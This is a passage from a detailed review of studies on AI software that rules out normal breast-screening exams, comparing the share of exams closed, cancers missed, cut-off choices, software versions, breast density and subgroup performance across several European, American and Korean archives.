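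These are upper limits because they assume that MRI would show every cancer diagnosed later, including tumours too small to see or not yet present. Some of the women whose cancers appeared at the next round might also have gained little from an earlier diagnosis. The extra imaging also doesn't help women whose exams the software has closed. In *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*, Dahlblom, Tingberg and colleagues (2023) explored a related idea in Malmö, using the AI score of an ordinary mammogram to choose which women should have tomosynthesis.

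### Malmö again: making room for tomosynthesis

In earlier studies, radiologists took 38% to 76% longer to read tomosynthesis than ordinary mammograms. Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022), in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, asked whether AI could offset this extra reading time. The Malmö trial was well suited to the question because every participant had both an ordinary mammogram and single-angle tomosynthesis, and each had its own pair of radiologists' readings.

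The researchers ran Transpara 1.7.0 on the tomosynthesis images of 14,772 women. Follow-up lasted until the next screening, 18 or 24 months later depending on age. The reference total of 157 cancers comprised 135 found at screening by either technique and 22 interval cancers. The researchers compared three strategies: treating exams with a score of 3 or less as normal and double reading the rest, replacing the second radiologist with AI, and using AI alone.

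| Strategy | Readings | Cancers found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, ordinary mammograms | 29,544 | 95 | 272 |
| Double reading, tomosynthesis | 29,544 | 127 | 404 |
| Rule-out, then double reading, tomosynthesis | 14,920 | 121 | 293 |
| One radiologist plus AI, tomosynthesis | 14,772 | 120 | 440 |
| AI alone, tomosynthesis | 0 | 99 | 229 |

Rule-out removed 49.5% of the exams from the radiologists' workload. Compared with double reading of all the tomosynthesis exams, it found six fewer cancers and produced 111 fewer false positives. Compared with double reading of ordinary mammograms, it found 26 more cancers, and the radiologists' total reading time would be about the same even if each tomosynthesis exam took twice as long to read. The extra cancers were found because of the better images, since double reading of tomosynthesis without the software found 32 more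 than double reading of ordinary mammograms. The software's contribution was to offset the longer reading time.

When interval cancers are counted as misses, sensitivity falls from 81% to 77%. The software classed the exams of nine women with cancer as normal. Two of the women had interval cancers and seven had screen-detected cancers. One of those seven had been found only in the reading of ordinary mammograms, so the tomosynthesis programme loses six screen-detected cancers.

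Rule-out produced 293 false positives, compared with 440 for one radiologist plus AI, but most of that difference comes from an assumption. When the AI flagged an exam that neither radiologist had flagged, no consensus meeting had taken place, so the researchers assumed a recall if the score was among the top 2%. This added 120 recalls, none of which found cancer. Without them, one radiologist plus AI would have had 320 false positives. Dahlblom and colleagues preferred to keep one radiologist on every exam because they expected fewer legal and psychological obstacles. They cite a survey in which 59% of women attending screening would trust a computer-only reading, compared with 84% for a computer and a person together.

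In a later simulation, *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* (Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist still reads the images. The AI score determines whether she reads the full stack of slices or a flat image computed from the stack, which takes less time to read.

### The four archives side by side

The table shows the share of exams closed and the share of screen-detected cancers lost. Lång et al. and Dahlblom et al. published most of the Malmö confidence intervals. The intervals for Stockholm and for zero losses in Malmö are calculated from the counts and are not adjusted for how the women were selected.

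| Archive and software | Cut-off | Exams closed | Cancers lost | Share lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, Transpara 1.7.0 | Below 5 | 60.5–62.6% | At least 12 of 791 | At least 1.5% |
| Malmö, Transpara 1.4.0 | Up to 2 | 19.1% | 0 of 68 | 0% (0–5.3%) |
| | Up to 3 | 28.4% | 2 of 68 | 2.9% (0.8–10.1%) |
| | Up to 4 | 41.7% | 4 of 68 | 5.9% (2.3–14.2%) |
| | Up to 5 | 53.0% | 7 of 68 | 10.3% (5.1–19.8%) |
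| Stockholm, Lunit | Lowest 60% | 60% | 0 of 347 | 0% (0–1.1%) |
| | Lowest 70% | 70% | 1 of 347 | 0.3% (0.1–1.6%) |
| | Lowest 80% | 80% | 9 of 347 | 2.6% (1.4–4.9%) |
| Malmö tomosynthesis, Transpara 1.7.0 | Up to 1 | 25% | 3 of 135 | 2% (0–6%) |
| | Up to 3 | 49.5% | 7 of 135 | 5% (2–10%) |
| | Up to 5 | 70% | 13 of 135 | 10% (5–16%) |

When about half of the exams were ruled out as normal, the newer Transpara version missed 5% of cancers on tomosynthesis, while the older one missed 10% on ordinary mammograms. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of improvement. The two Malmö studies also drew on the same trial, so they share many of the same women. The tomosynthesis study was a harder test for the software, because double reading of ordinary mammograms had missed 40 of its 135 screen-detected cancers.

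The same cut-off ruled out different shares of exams in different studies. A cut-off of 5 ruled out 53% of exams in Malmö, 60.5% to 62.6% in Copenhagen and 70% with tomosynthesis. A programme that copied its cut-off from a published study could easily rule out far more exams than it intended.

### How far can an archive be trusted?

For plain rule-out, an archive records what radiologists decided about each exam that the software would close, so researchers don't have to guess whether a lost cancer would have led to a recall. They can also try many cut-offs on the same exams without risk to any woman.

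The archives do not show what would have happened after the software flagged an exam that radiologists had cleared. The Malmö simulation therefore invented consensus decisions, and the Copenhagen simulation assumed direct recall, although the women whom only the software would have recalled never had a work-up. As in the German simulations, such a recall counts as successful if the woman had an interval cancer, even if doctors would not have found it at the time. It counts as a false alarm if no cancer was diagnosed during follow-up, even though a biopsy might have found a slow-growing tumour. The first rule can overstate cancer detection and the second can understate it, and the archives cannot show which error is larger.

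Some cancers are missing from the archive records. The Malmö trial was unusual in revealing some of them, because tomosynthesis found cancers that double reading of ordinary mammograms had missed. Lång and colleagues defined a normal exam by the mammography results alone, so they counted these women as normal. Some of the exams that AI appeared to rule out safely in their study may therefore have contained a cancer. This doesn't affect the comparison with double reading, since the radiologists missed those cancers too, but it matters to anyone who wants to tell a woman that a ruled-out exam is free of cancer.

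Archived decisions also can't show how radiologists would read a changed workload. In Malmö, ruling out mammograms with scores up to 5 would have raised the cancer rate among the remaining ordinary mammograms from 7.1 to 13.6 per 1,000. Dahlblom and colleagues expected such a change to have only limited effects if double reading and consensus stayed in place. But Lång and colleagues thought that radiologists who knew the scores would probably change their decisions, affecting both sensitivity and specificity.

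Vejborg points out that radiologists can also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, whereas the software uses only the current exam. A small change since the last visit can therefore lead a radiologist to recall a woman whose current images get a low score.

All four sets of images date from 2015 or earlier, and the products have changed since. By February 2026, the Capital Region was using Transpara 2.1.0-B. In the 2025 Norwegian study, which used Vara's software, ruling out half of the exams as normal missed 0.35% of screen-detected cancers, a much smaller share than in either Malmö study.

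## Do results from other countries and from tomosynthesis agree?

The Danish and Swedish mammograms date from 2015 or earlier. In 2026, Nataliia Moshina and colleagues in Norway published a simulation in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that used newer software and newer images, from 30,724 tomosynthesis exams. Their proposal would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Yao and Chae (2026) in the same journal.

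### Which readings does the Norwegian proposal remove?

Yao and Chae describe a first reading by the AI, after which only high-risk exams go to a radiologist for a "second read". One radiologist may still read every exam, with the AI selecting which exams need another reading. In a double-reading programme, that design could reduce human readings by at most 50%, so if the 70% refers to all human readings, some exams must not be read by any radiologist.

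The AI closes 70% of exams if two radiologists read each referred exam, or 40% if only one does. The higher figure is more likely. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, describe what are almost certainly the same exams, taken in Bergen in 2018 and 2019 and scored by Transpara 2.1.0-A. They class scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, and the developers of an earlier version intended those scores to cover about 70% of screening exams. On a weaker interpretation, the 70% refers only to second readings, so the saving would be 35% and a radiologist would still see every exam.

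If the AI does close 70% of exams, the result agrees well with the Norwegian study by Hovda and colleagues, which used Vara's software on a million ordinary mammograms. In that study, closing 70% of exams missed 1.8% of screen-detected cancers. The share of cancers missed is therefore similar for two products and two kinds of image in the same national programme.

The Bergen figure is based on few cancers. At Norway's 2024 detection rate of 0.63%, 30,724 exams would include about 190 screen-detected cancers, and 2.7% of those is about five. Five out of 190 is compatible with a true loss of 1% to 6%. Tomosynthesis usually finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, so the actual number of screen-detected cancers is probably a little higher than 190.

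Even so, 2.7% looks better than the result from Malmö, where closing 70% of tomosynthesis exams missed 13 of 135 cancers, or 10%. The Malmö study used Transpara 1.7.0 and images from a single angle, while the Bergen exams had images from two, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the software.

Moshina's team also tested whether the software did better when it could compare an exam with the woman's earlier ones. Vejborg had described this comparison as an advantage radiologists have over AI. In Bergen, the comparison made no significant difference to the AUC, which was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together.

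### An American test with no missed cancers

Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, trained a system on about 500,000 exams from New York University's hospitals. It reads ordinary mammograms, tomosynthesis slices and the flat images that a computer builds from those slices. Separate networks score each kind of image. For each breast, the system averages the scores across angles, then takes a weighted average across the three kinds of image. The exam's score is the higher of the two breast scores.

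Park and colleagues then looked for the cut-off that would let the AI rule out the most exams without missing a cancer. At that cut-off, the AI ruled out 43.8% of the exams in their test set and avoided 31.7% of the unnecessary recalls.

The program missed no cancers because the researchers set the cut-off at the lowest score of any exam with cancer in that test set. Even a poor program would achieve 100% sensitivity this way, but it would close fewer exams, so the informative figure is the 43.8% of exams closed.

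New patients could have cancers that score lower. If a test set contains *k* cancers and the next cancer comes from the same population, the chance that it scores below all of them is

1 / (*k* + 1)

The New York test set covered 38,368 breasts, or about 19,000 exams. If radiologists found cancer as often as in the San Francisco archive, in about 63 of every 10,000 exams, the set included about 120 cancers. On average, a cut-off chosen this way would then miss about 0.8% of future cancers, and in 19 out of 20 such tests the true share missed would be below 2.5%. That would still be a good result for closing over two fifths of exams.

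Sossavi and colleagues report that Yala's 2019 simulation used a similar cut-off, set just low enough to avoid ruling out any cancer that radiologists had found in a separate validation set. On 26,540 other exams, it missed one of 173 such cancers (0.6%) and ruled out only 19% of exams as normal, less than half the New York share.

Park and colleagues counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days of the exam. Most cancers that the radiologist overlooked would be found later, so the study counted those women as healthy. "No missed cancer" therefore means that the AI would not have ruled out any exam that led to a cancer diagnosis within 120 days.

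The system's accuracy also varied widely across seven outside collections of images, with AUCs from 0.827 to 0.996. A hospital that used the New York cut-off could therefore rule out a very different share of its exams and miss a different share of its cancers.

### Older tomosynthesis studies

Two earlier groups had tried rule-out on tomosynthesis, partly because it takes longer to read. In Spain, Raya-Povedano and colleagues used 15,987 pairs of exams from a trial in Córdoba. Each pair was an ordinary mammogram and a tomosynthesis exam of the same woman, so differences between women could not skew the comparison. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes how they used Transpara 1.6 in 2021 to simulate an autonomous design based on the least suspicious exams. AITIC has since used a partly autonomous design in live screening, including on tomosynthesis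 exams.

Shoshan, Bakalo and colleagues in Israel built their own network to filter out cancer-free tomosynthesis exams. Allegretto reports in *Could AI help reduce DBT workloads?* that the network reduced the workload by nearly 40% while remaining as accurate as radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues left the Israeli study out of their review because it had fewer than 10,000 exams.

### One review, three designs

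Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million exams, found through a search that ended in January 2024. In the five studies they classed as triage, the designs with AI found 2% more cancers than ordinary reading (95% interval, 2% fewer to 7% more) and recalled 11% fewer women (4% to 18% fewer).

These averages combine designs that should be considered separately here, including that of MASAI, in which a radiologist read every exam. Sossavi and colleagues give no separate pooled result for rule-out before one radiologist, rule-out before two radiologists or decision referral, and there are too few studies for such a result to be very informative. The table therefore shows individual results, including those of a decision-referral simulation from Turkey by Seker and colleagues (2024). The review lists the simulation's decision-referral figures but leaves them out of the pooled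 result. The Turkish counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Design | Data | Cancers found, with AI / without | Women recalled, with AI / without | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out, then one radiologist | United States, Yala | 172 / 173 | 1,707 / 1,897 | 19% |
| Rule-out, then two radiologists | Malmö, tomosynthesis | 121 / 127 | 415 / 532 | 49% |
| Decision referral, one radiologist | Germany, Leibig | 2,508 / 2,439 | 7,071 / 7,723 | 63% |
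| Decision referral, one radiologist | Turkey, Seker | 100 / 68 | 825 / 1,168 | 70% |
| Decision referral, two radiologists | Copenhagen, Lauritzen | 779 / 791 | 2,357 / 2,898 | 63% |

Rule-out reduced the number of cancers detected in both studies that tested it. Decision referral increased the number detected in two studies and reduced it in Copenhagen, where it was compared with the whole double-reading programme.

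The German study has about two thirds of the weight in the pooled figure for cancer detection, based on a recalculation from the published counts, because its test set contained so many cancers. It is also the least suitable study for the purpose, because it used a single radiologist as the comparison and its "recalls" in the table are flags from before the consensus meeting. When the German study and MASAI are excluded, the pooled result from the other three is about 2% fewer cancers detected than with ordinary reading, with an interval from 10% fewer to 7% more.

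Even that interval is misleading, because the calculation treats the readings with and without AI as if they came from different women. In Malmö, where both readings came from the same women, rule-out lost six cancers and gained none, a statistically significant loss (P = 0.031). The calculation for separate groups gives a range from 26% fewer cancers to 22% more, although rule-out cannot find more cancers because it only removes exams from reading.

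The review's figures for saved reading need similar care. Sossavi and colleagues write that triage cut initial readings by 44% (the figure from MASAI) to 70%, but their table gives 19% for Yala's study.

They also rated each study's risk of bias, judging the risk from patient selection high in the German study and unclear in Yala's, which gave too little detail about who was included. The Turkish team chose its cut-off using the same exams it tested on, which probably explains part of its unusually large gain. Only seven of the 13 studies checked women with negative results against a cancer registry. The Malmö and Copenhagen studies come out best, and neither found more cancers than double reading.

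### Why the percentages differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between software versions. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) used 122,969 Norwegian exams. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 exams from the same programme. This tests an update more cleanly than comparing Malmö with Bergen, because both versions read exams from the same women and machines. Moshina and colleagues cite the 2026 study when they warn that performance may vary substantially between versions. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next.

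The same software produces different percentages when the share of women with cancer changes. In the 2019 feasibility study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, a quarter of the exams showed cancer. The cut-off that closed 47% of all exams, but only 7% of those with cancer, must have closed about 60% of those without cancer. In ordinary screening, almost no exams show cancer, so the same cut-off would close about 60% of the total if healthy women's exams scored similarly there. The share of closed exams with cancer would fall from 3.7% to about 0.07%, even though the software would be no better at recognising cancer.

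The number of readers also matters, because a cancer counts as lost only if the readers would otherwise have found it. In the German test set, the software closed the exams of 30 of every 1,000 cancers as normal. That was a loss of 30 compared with double reading, but 15 to 30 compared with the average single radiologist. American studies usually compare the software with one reader, so they will tend to show smaller losses than European studies of the same software.

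Counting cancers found during follow-up makes a larger difference to the share missed. In the million-exam study, Hovda and colleagues found that the 70% of exams with the lowest scores included 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers and 34.5% of the interval cancers. Ruling out those exams would miss 9.4% of all known cancers, about five times the share for screen-detected cancers alone, with the same software, women and cut-off.

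The results from Bergen follow the same pattern. Of the 46 interval cancers that Moshina and colleagues reviewed, 19 (41%) had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists who knew where each tumour had later appeared looked back at the screening images. They saw nothing that would have justified a recall in 12 of the 19 cases, and an obvious cancer in only one. Screening had not led to a diagnosis in any of the 19, so they count towards the gross false omission rate but not the net one.

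The choice of cut-off is the easiest difference to remove. Lauritzen's, Leibig's and Yala's teams set their cut-offs on exams separate from those they tested, and the Malmö tomosynthesis team chose a score of 3 in advance to close about half of the exams. Park's, Seker's and Hovda's teams set theirs on the exams they were testing. Hovda's team fixed only the share of exams to close, which inflates the software's measured performance much less than choosing the cut-off after seeing which exams held cancer. Anyone comparing a new product with these studies should therefore ask for the cancers it missed at a cut-off that the developer set before the test began.

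## Which cancers would be closed as normal?

When the AI closes the exam of a woman with cancer, the harm to her depends on what radiologists would have done with it. If they would have recalled her, she loses a diagnosis, which is the new harm that rule-out causes. If the cancer is visible but radiologists would have overlooked it too, it is found later either way, often as an interval cancer. No reader could have found the other cancers on the same mammogram, because dense tissue hides them or they are still too small or not yet present.

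### One woman or eight?

The invented cohort of 10,000 women had 48 screen-detected and 18 interval cancers. The AI closed half of the exams as normal, including those of three women with a visible cancer. Radiologists would have recalled one of these women. If the other two notice symptoms before their next invitation, theirs count as interval cancers. Ten more women had tumours that didn't show on the mammogram. Because the AI can't detect these tumours and closed half of all exams, it would have closed about five of the ten.

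| Cancers counted | In closed exams | In the whole cohort | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected only | 1 | 48 | 2% |
| All visible on the mammogram | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Screen-detected and interval | 8 | 66 | 12% |

With the same software, cut-off and women, the share of cancers closed as normal rises from 2% to 12%, but only one woman is worse off than under double reading. The programme detects 47 of the 66 known cancers instead of 48, which lowers its sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points. That woman is also the only one counted in the net false omission rate.

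In the million Norwegian exams that Hovda and colleagues studied, the lowest-scoring 70% included 625 interval cancers. Radiologists would have to look back at the screening images to learn how many of those cancers were visible.

*Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) reports a review of 148 American women diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months of a negative mammogram. At least three radiologists examined each case. They classed 17% as reading errors and 26% as having slight signs that justified action. Another 22% had signs too slight to act on, 30% had nothing visible, and technical faults explained the remaining 5%. The AI gave a score of 8 or more to 90% of the reading errors and 89% of the cases with actionable signs. A rule that closed mammograms scoring 1 to 7 as normal would therefore have closed only about one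 in ten of the cancers that radiologists should have caught.

The boundary between overlooked and invisible cancers is not sharp. Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer look harder than a radiologist does in daily screening. Software can also detect cancers on mammograms where radiologists saw no sign of them. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* describes 40 such cancers, 39 of them in dense breasts.

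### What low-scoring cancers look like

Hovda and colleagues had enough cancers to compare those the software would close with those it rated most suspicious. In the table, low means the lowest 70% of scores and high means the top 3%. Grade, from 1 to 3, describes how abnormal the cells look, and grade 3 cancers usually grow fastest. Triple-negative cancers lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs act on, and also tend to grow fast. All rows after the first refer to invasive cancers, which have grown beyond the milk ducts.

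| | Screen-detected, low score (107) | Screen-detected, high score (4,871) | Interval, low score (625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 85% | 83% | 93% |
| Median diameter | 10 mm | 13 mm | 16 mm |
| Grade 3 | 17% | 20% | 39% |
| Spread to lymph nodes | 18% | 21% | 31% |
| Triple-negative | 9% | 5% | 19% |

The low-scoring screen-detected cancers were somewhat smaller than the high-scoring ones, but not much less dangerous by the other measures. Nearly one in five had spread to the lymph nodes. The interval cancers look worse, partly because doctors measured them at diagnosis, up to two years after the mammogram.

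The high-scoring and low-scoring screen-detected cancers also looked different on the images. Spiculated masses, which are lumps with spikes radiating from the edge, made up 47% of the high-scoring invasive cancers and 22% of the low-scoring ones. Cancers that showed only as calcifications, tiny specks of calcium, made up 12% and 1%. The most common sign among the low-scoring cancers was an asymmetry, an area that looks denser in one breast than in the other, at 35%. Asymmetries and plain masses are often harmless, and radiologists use a woman's earlier mammograms to tell whether they are new. This may explain why software without access to earlier mammograms does worse on these signs.

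Some of the 107 were borderline for radiologists too. In 40 cases, one radiologist had scored the exam as negative and the other had given it a 2, for "probably benign". In 12 cases, both radiologists had given a score of 3 or more, which makes these misses the hardest to justify. Hovda and colleagues write that the software should most likely have rated those 12 higher.

The older software tested in Malmö also missed obvious tumours. It scored seven cancers at 5 or below, according to *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*. Three were tubular cancers of 7 mm or less, a type that grows slowly, but three others measured 20 mm. Six of the seven were spiculated masses in dense breasts. Lång and colleagues had expected lobular cancers to be a problem because they can be hard to see, but the software gave high-risk scores to 10 of 11, and to every cancer that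 showed mainly as calcifications.

### What a software update changed

The same product improved considerably between versions 1.7 and 2.1, at least for cancers that radiologists can find. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, give the number of cancers at each score. With either version, closing exams scored 1 to 7 would have removed about 68% of all exams.

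| In exams scoring 1 to 7 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers, of 737 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers, of 200 | 61 | 67 |
| Needless recalls, of 3,071 | 1,259 | 1,092 |

The update cut the new harm by two thirds and left the number of interval cancers roughly unchanged, as expected if most of the low-scoring ones were invisible at screening. It also closed fewer of the exams that had led to needless recalls, but the number of needless recalls avoided for each cancer lost still rose from 39 to 109. This is almost equal to the break-even point of 111 that Fan and colleagues estimated for European double reading, before counting any saved reading time.

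The updated version performed better overall, but it gave lower scores to eleven screen-detected cancers that the earlier version had given the top score. Both radiologists had considered three of these cancers at least moderately suspicious.

### Studies of cancers that AI missed

Most 2025 and 2026 studies of "AI-missed" cancers use a recall cut-off, which is far higher than a cut-off for closing exams as normal. A cautious rule-out design would therefore still have sent many of these cancers to a radiologist. The studies are more useful for showing which kinds of tumour get low scores than for estimating how many cancers a programme would close as normal.

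The largest study, led by Ok Hee Woo in Seoul, covered 1,097 invasive cancers. Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* that Lunit's software missed 154 of them (14%). The study counted a cancer as missed whenever the software failed to mark the right spot, even if something else raised the exam's score. Three radiologists judged that 95 of the 154 were visible enough to act on. Of these 95 misses, 56 were due to dense tissue, 22 to a position outside the usual glandular area, 12 to distorted tissue without a clear lump, and five to faint calcifications. The software missed 17% of luminal cancers, which respond to hormones and often grow slowly, and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers, which grow faster. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed, according to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*.

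Results from ordinary screening are similar, though based on fewer cases. In a Korean trial with 24,543 women and 148 cancers, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Breast Cancers Detected and Missed by AI-CAD*, found that the software classed 94% of exams as negative. Those exams included 12 cancers that radiologists had recalled, or 8% of the 148 cancers. The software gave lower scores to asymmetries and to luminal A cancers, the slower-growing luminal type.

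Two smaller studies agree on size but not on density. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the 15 cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that human readers missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the eight cancers that AI missed averaged 10 mm, and all were in non-dense breasts.

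Small cancers are not always slow-growing. The prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists each cancer its software missed, and four of them had scores of 7 or less. One was a low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ. The other three were invasive cancers without oestrogen or HER2 receptors, and two of those were grade 3. None of the four had spread to the lymph nodes. These cases show that an aggressive tumour can receive a very low score, though four cases are weak evidence of how often this happens.

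### Different cut-offs for different breasts

Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. They also carry a higher risk of cancer. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a rule-out programme should take density into account. They used 99,489 exams taken in Stavanger and Bergen between 2013 and 2019, scored by Transpara 1.7.0. A second program measured the share of dense tissue and sorted the exams into four density grades.

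| Density grade | Screen-detected cancers | Of these, scoring 1 to 7 | Interval cancers | Sensitivity of double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fatty) | 81 | 7 (8.6%) | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 369 | 9 (2.4%) | 81 | 82% |
| 3 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 80 | 71% |
| 4 (extremely dense) | 38 | 0 | 25 | 60% |

The software gave low scores to a larger share of screen-detected cancers in fatty breasts than in denser ones, although tumours should be easiest to see in fatty breasts. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it depends on seven cancers. Selection may explain part of it. In dense breasts, screening detects only the more conspicuous tumours, and the subtle ones turn up later as interval cancers. The screen-detected cancers in dense breasts would then be easier for the software to find.

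Bergan and colleagues compared two uniform cut-offs with three that varied by density.

| Scores closed | Exams closed | Screen-detected cancers lost, of 688 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 in all women | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) |
| 1 to 7 in all women | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) |
| 1 to 9 in grade 4, 1 to 7 in the others | 72.1% | 23 (3.3%) |
| 1 to 9 in grades 3 and 4, 1 to 7 in the others | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) |
| 1 to 9 in grades 3 and 4, none in the others | 26.6% | 17 (2.5%) |

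The density-specific rules gained little. Closing scores of 8 and 9 in extremely dense breasts removed another 1,268 exams and lost two more cancers, or 16 per 10,000 exams, compared with only 4 per 10,000 when the uniform cut-off was raised from 5 to 7. Extending the looser rule to grade 3 lost 20 per 10,000. Doing the same in grade 2 would have lost 33 per 10,000, so density helps to choose where to close more exams once a programme has already closed 70%. The last rule in the table is plainly poor, because it loses more cancers than closing scores of 1 to 5 and saves less than half as much reading.

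These losses exclude interval cancers. Thirteen of the 25 interval cancers in extremely dense breasts scored below 10, so closing exams with scores of 1 to 9 would have closed 15 of the 63 known cancers in that group, almost a quarter. Radiologists had also missed those 13, so having them read those exams would not obviously have helped. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends magnetic resonance imaging every two to four years for women with extremely dense breasts. This is more likely to find such tumours than rereading the same mammogram.

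### What does a delayed diagnosis cost?

How much a tumour in a closed exam grows before a symptom or a later screening round reveals it depends on how quickly its cells multiply. If the volume doubles every *T* months, a tumour with diameter *d*₀ today will after *t* months measure

*d* = *d*₀ × 2<sup>*t*/(3*T*)</sup>

Two hypothetical women each have a 10 mm tumour in an exam closed as normal. The first woman's tumour doubles in volume every 12 months, so its diameter is 16 mm when she returns two years later. The second woman's tumour doubles in volume every three months. It reaches 20 mm after nine months and 40 mm after 18, and she will probably feel a lump before her next invitation. Her diagnosis is delayed for less time, but her cancer has much more opportunity to spread.

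Interval cancers have a worse outlook than screen-detected ones because they tend to be larger or more aggressive, as the Cambridge radiologist Fiona Gilbert explains in Applied Radiation Oncology's *AI Tool Shows Promise in Detecting Hard-to-Find Breast Cancers* (2025). That difference overstates the harm of closing an exam as normal, because fast-growing tumours are more likely to become interval cancers and many interval cancers were not there to be found at screening. In the Bergen review by Moshina and colleagues, 17 of the 19 interval cancers with nothing visible at screening were diagnosed more than a year afterwards. All 15 invasive cancers with a known grade in that group were grade 2 or 3.

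The women who could be harmed are those radiologists would have recalled, and archives can't show what would have happened to them if their exams had been closed, because they were treated. Their tumour features allow only a rough estimate. Closing 70% of the Norwegian exams would have missed 15 screen-detected cancers per 100,000 closed exams. At least two of those 15 had already spread to lymph nodes, and about two were grade 3. For these women, a delay of months could change both the treatment and the chance of survival. A delay would probably matter less for most of the others, who had small luminal A cancers, but no study has followed such women.

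### Would some of these cancers never have caused harm?

Screening finds some tumours that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, which is called overdiagnosis. Treating these tumours does only harm. If the AI closed mainly such cancers as normal, the loss in detection would be partly a benefit. The three small tubular cancers in Malmö give this argument some support.

The larger archives support it less. Ductal carcinoma in situ is the usual example of a cancer that may stay harmless, and the software detects it well because it often appears as calcifications. In the density study by Bergan and colleagues, in situ cancers made up 19% of the screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 but 6% of those with lower scores (4 of 71). In Hovda's larger archive, they made up 17% of high-scoring and 15% of low-scoring cancers. Neither archive gives evidence that rule-out preferentially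 closes in situ cancers.

The AI score also measures how suspicious the image looks, which is a poor guide to how the tumour will behave. A faint asymmetry can be a slow luminal cancer or a triple-negative one. Missing a harmless tumour may only delay the same treatment, because the next screening round can find it. A programme that wants less overdiagnosis would do better to raise its threshold for recalling women with low-risk findings, because doctors would then see the findings they leave alone.

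### Are the misses spread evenly?

AI accuracy varies with age. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems, and all were significantly more accurate in women over 70 than in women in their forties. In the Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers, women whose cancers the AI missed were on average 49.7 years old, compared with 55.1 for the others, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Cut-offs also don't transfer well between age groups. In the three-system study, setting the recall cut-off using only women in their forties and applying it to everyone raised the false positive rate by 130% to 232%. A rule-out cut-off set on the wrong age group could likewise close far more or fewer exams than intended, which matters as programmes extend to women in their forties.

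Studies disagree on how breast density affects which cancers are missed. Dense tissue was the most common reason for a miss in the Korean study, but in Norway the share of screen-detected cancers that the software closed as normal was highest in fatty breasts. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports both patterns for a single model. In one American collection of images, the model's sensitivity was lower in the least dense breasts than in the densest, while in another collection it fell as density rose.

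In the same study, the overall sensitivity for Black women masked a sensitivity of only 62% among those with the least dense breasts. By contrast, *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) found robust performance across age, race and ethnicity in a test on 1,368 cancers.

British studies are also mostly reassuring, but they compare AI with a human reader instead of testing rule-out. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no notable differences between the AI and the first radiologist by age, deprivation, ethnicity or density, though the AI's sensitivity was about five percentage points lower for women of mixed ethnicity, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which used 306,839 exams, AI as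 a second reader met its safety targets in every subgroup.

Even studies of this size have few cancers in each group. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300. If rule-out closed 3% of screen-detected cancers as normal, it would close about nine in a group with 300, but an observed count of nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%. None of these studies reports how many cancers a rule-out cut-off would close in each ethnic group, so it is not yet known whether the proportion would differ between groups.

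Rule-out programmes may need to handle women who have already had breast cancer separately. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 309 new cancers in the opposite breast that AI, radiologists or both found. AI missed 38 of them, and 68% of those were in women who had had breast-conserving surgery for their first cancer, compared with 53% of the cancers that both found. Until rule-out is tested in this group, a programme could send all of these women's exams to radiologists.

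## Can AI also recall women by itself, or read every mammogram alone?

Under rule-out, people still make every decision to recall a woman. Software could also recall the women with the highest scores, as it does in some versions of decision referral, or it could work standalone and decide every exam.

### From a warning to a recall

What happens after a score above the upper cut-off depends on the design. A safety net only warns the radiologist, who still decides. With automatic referral, the exam goes to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist flagged it, and the radiologists there decide. With direct recall, which the Copenhagen simulation assumed for its top scores, the woman is invited for further tests even though no radiologist has looked at her mammogram.

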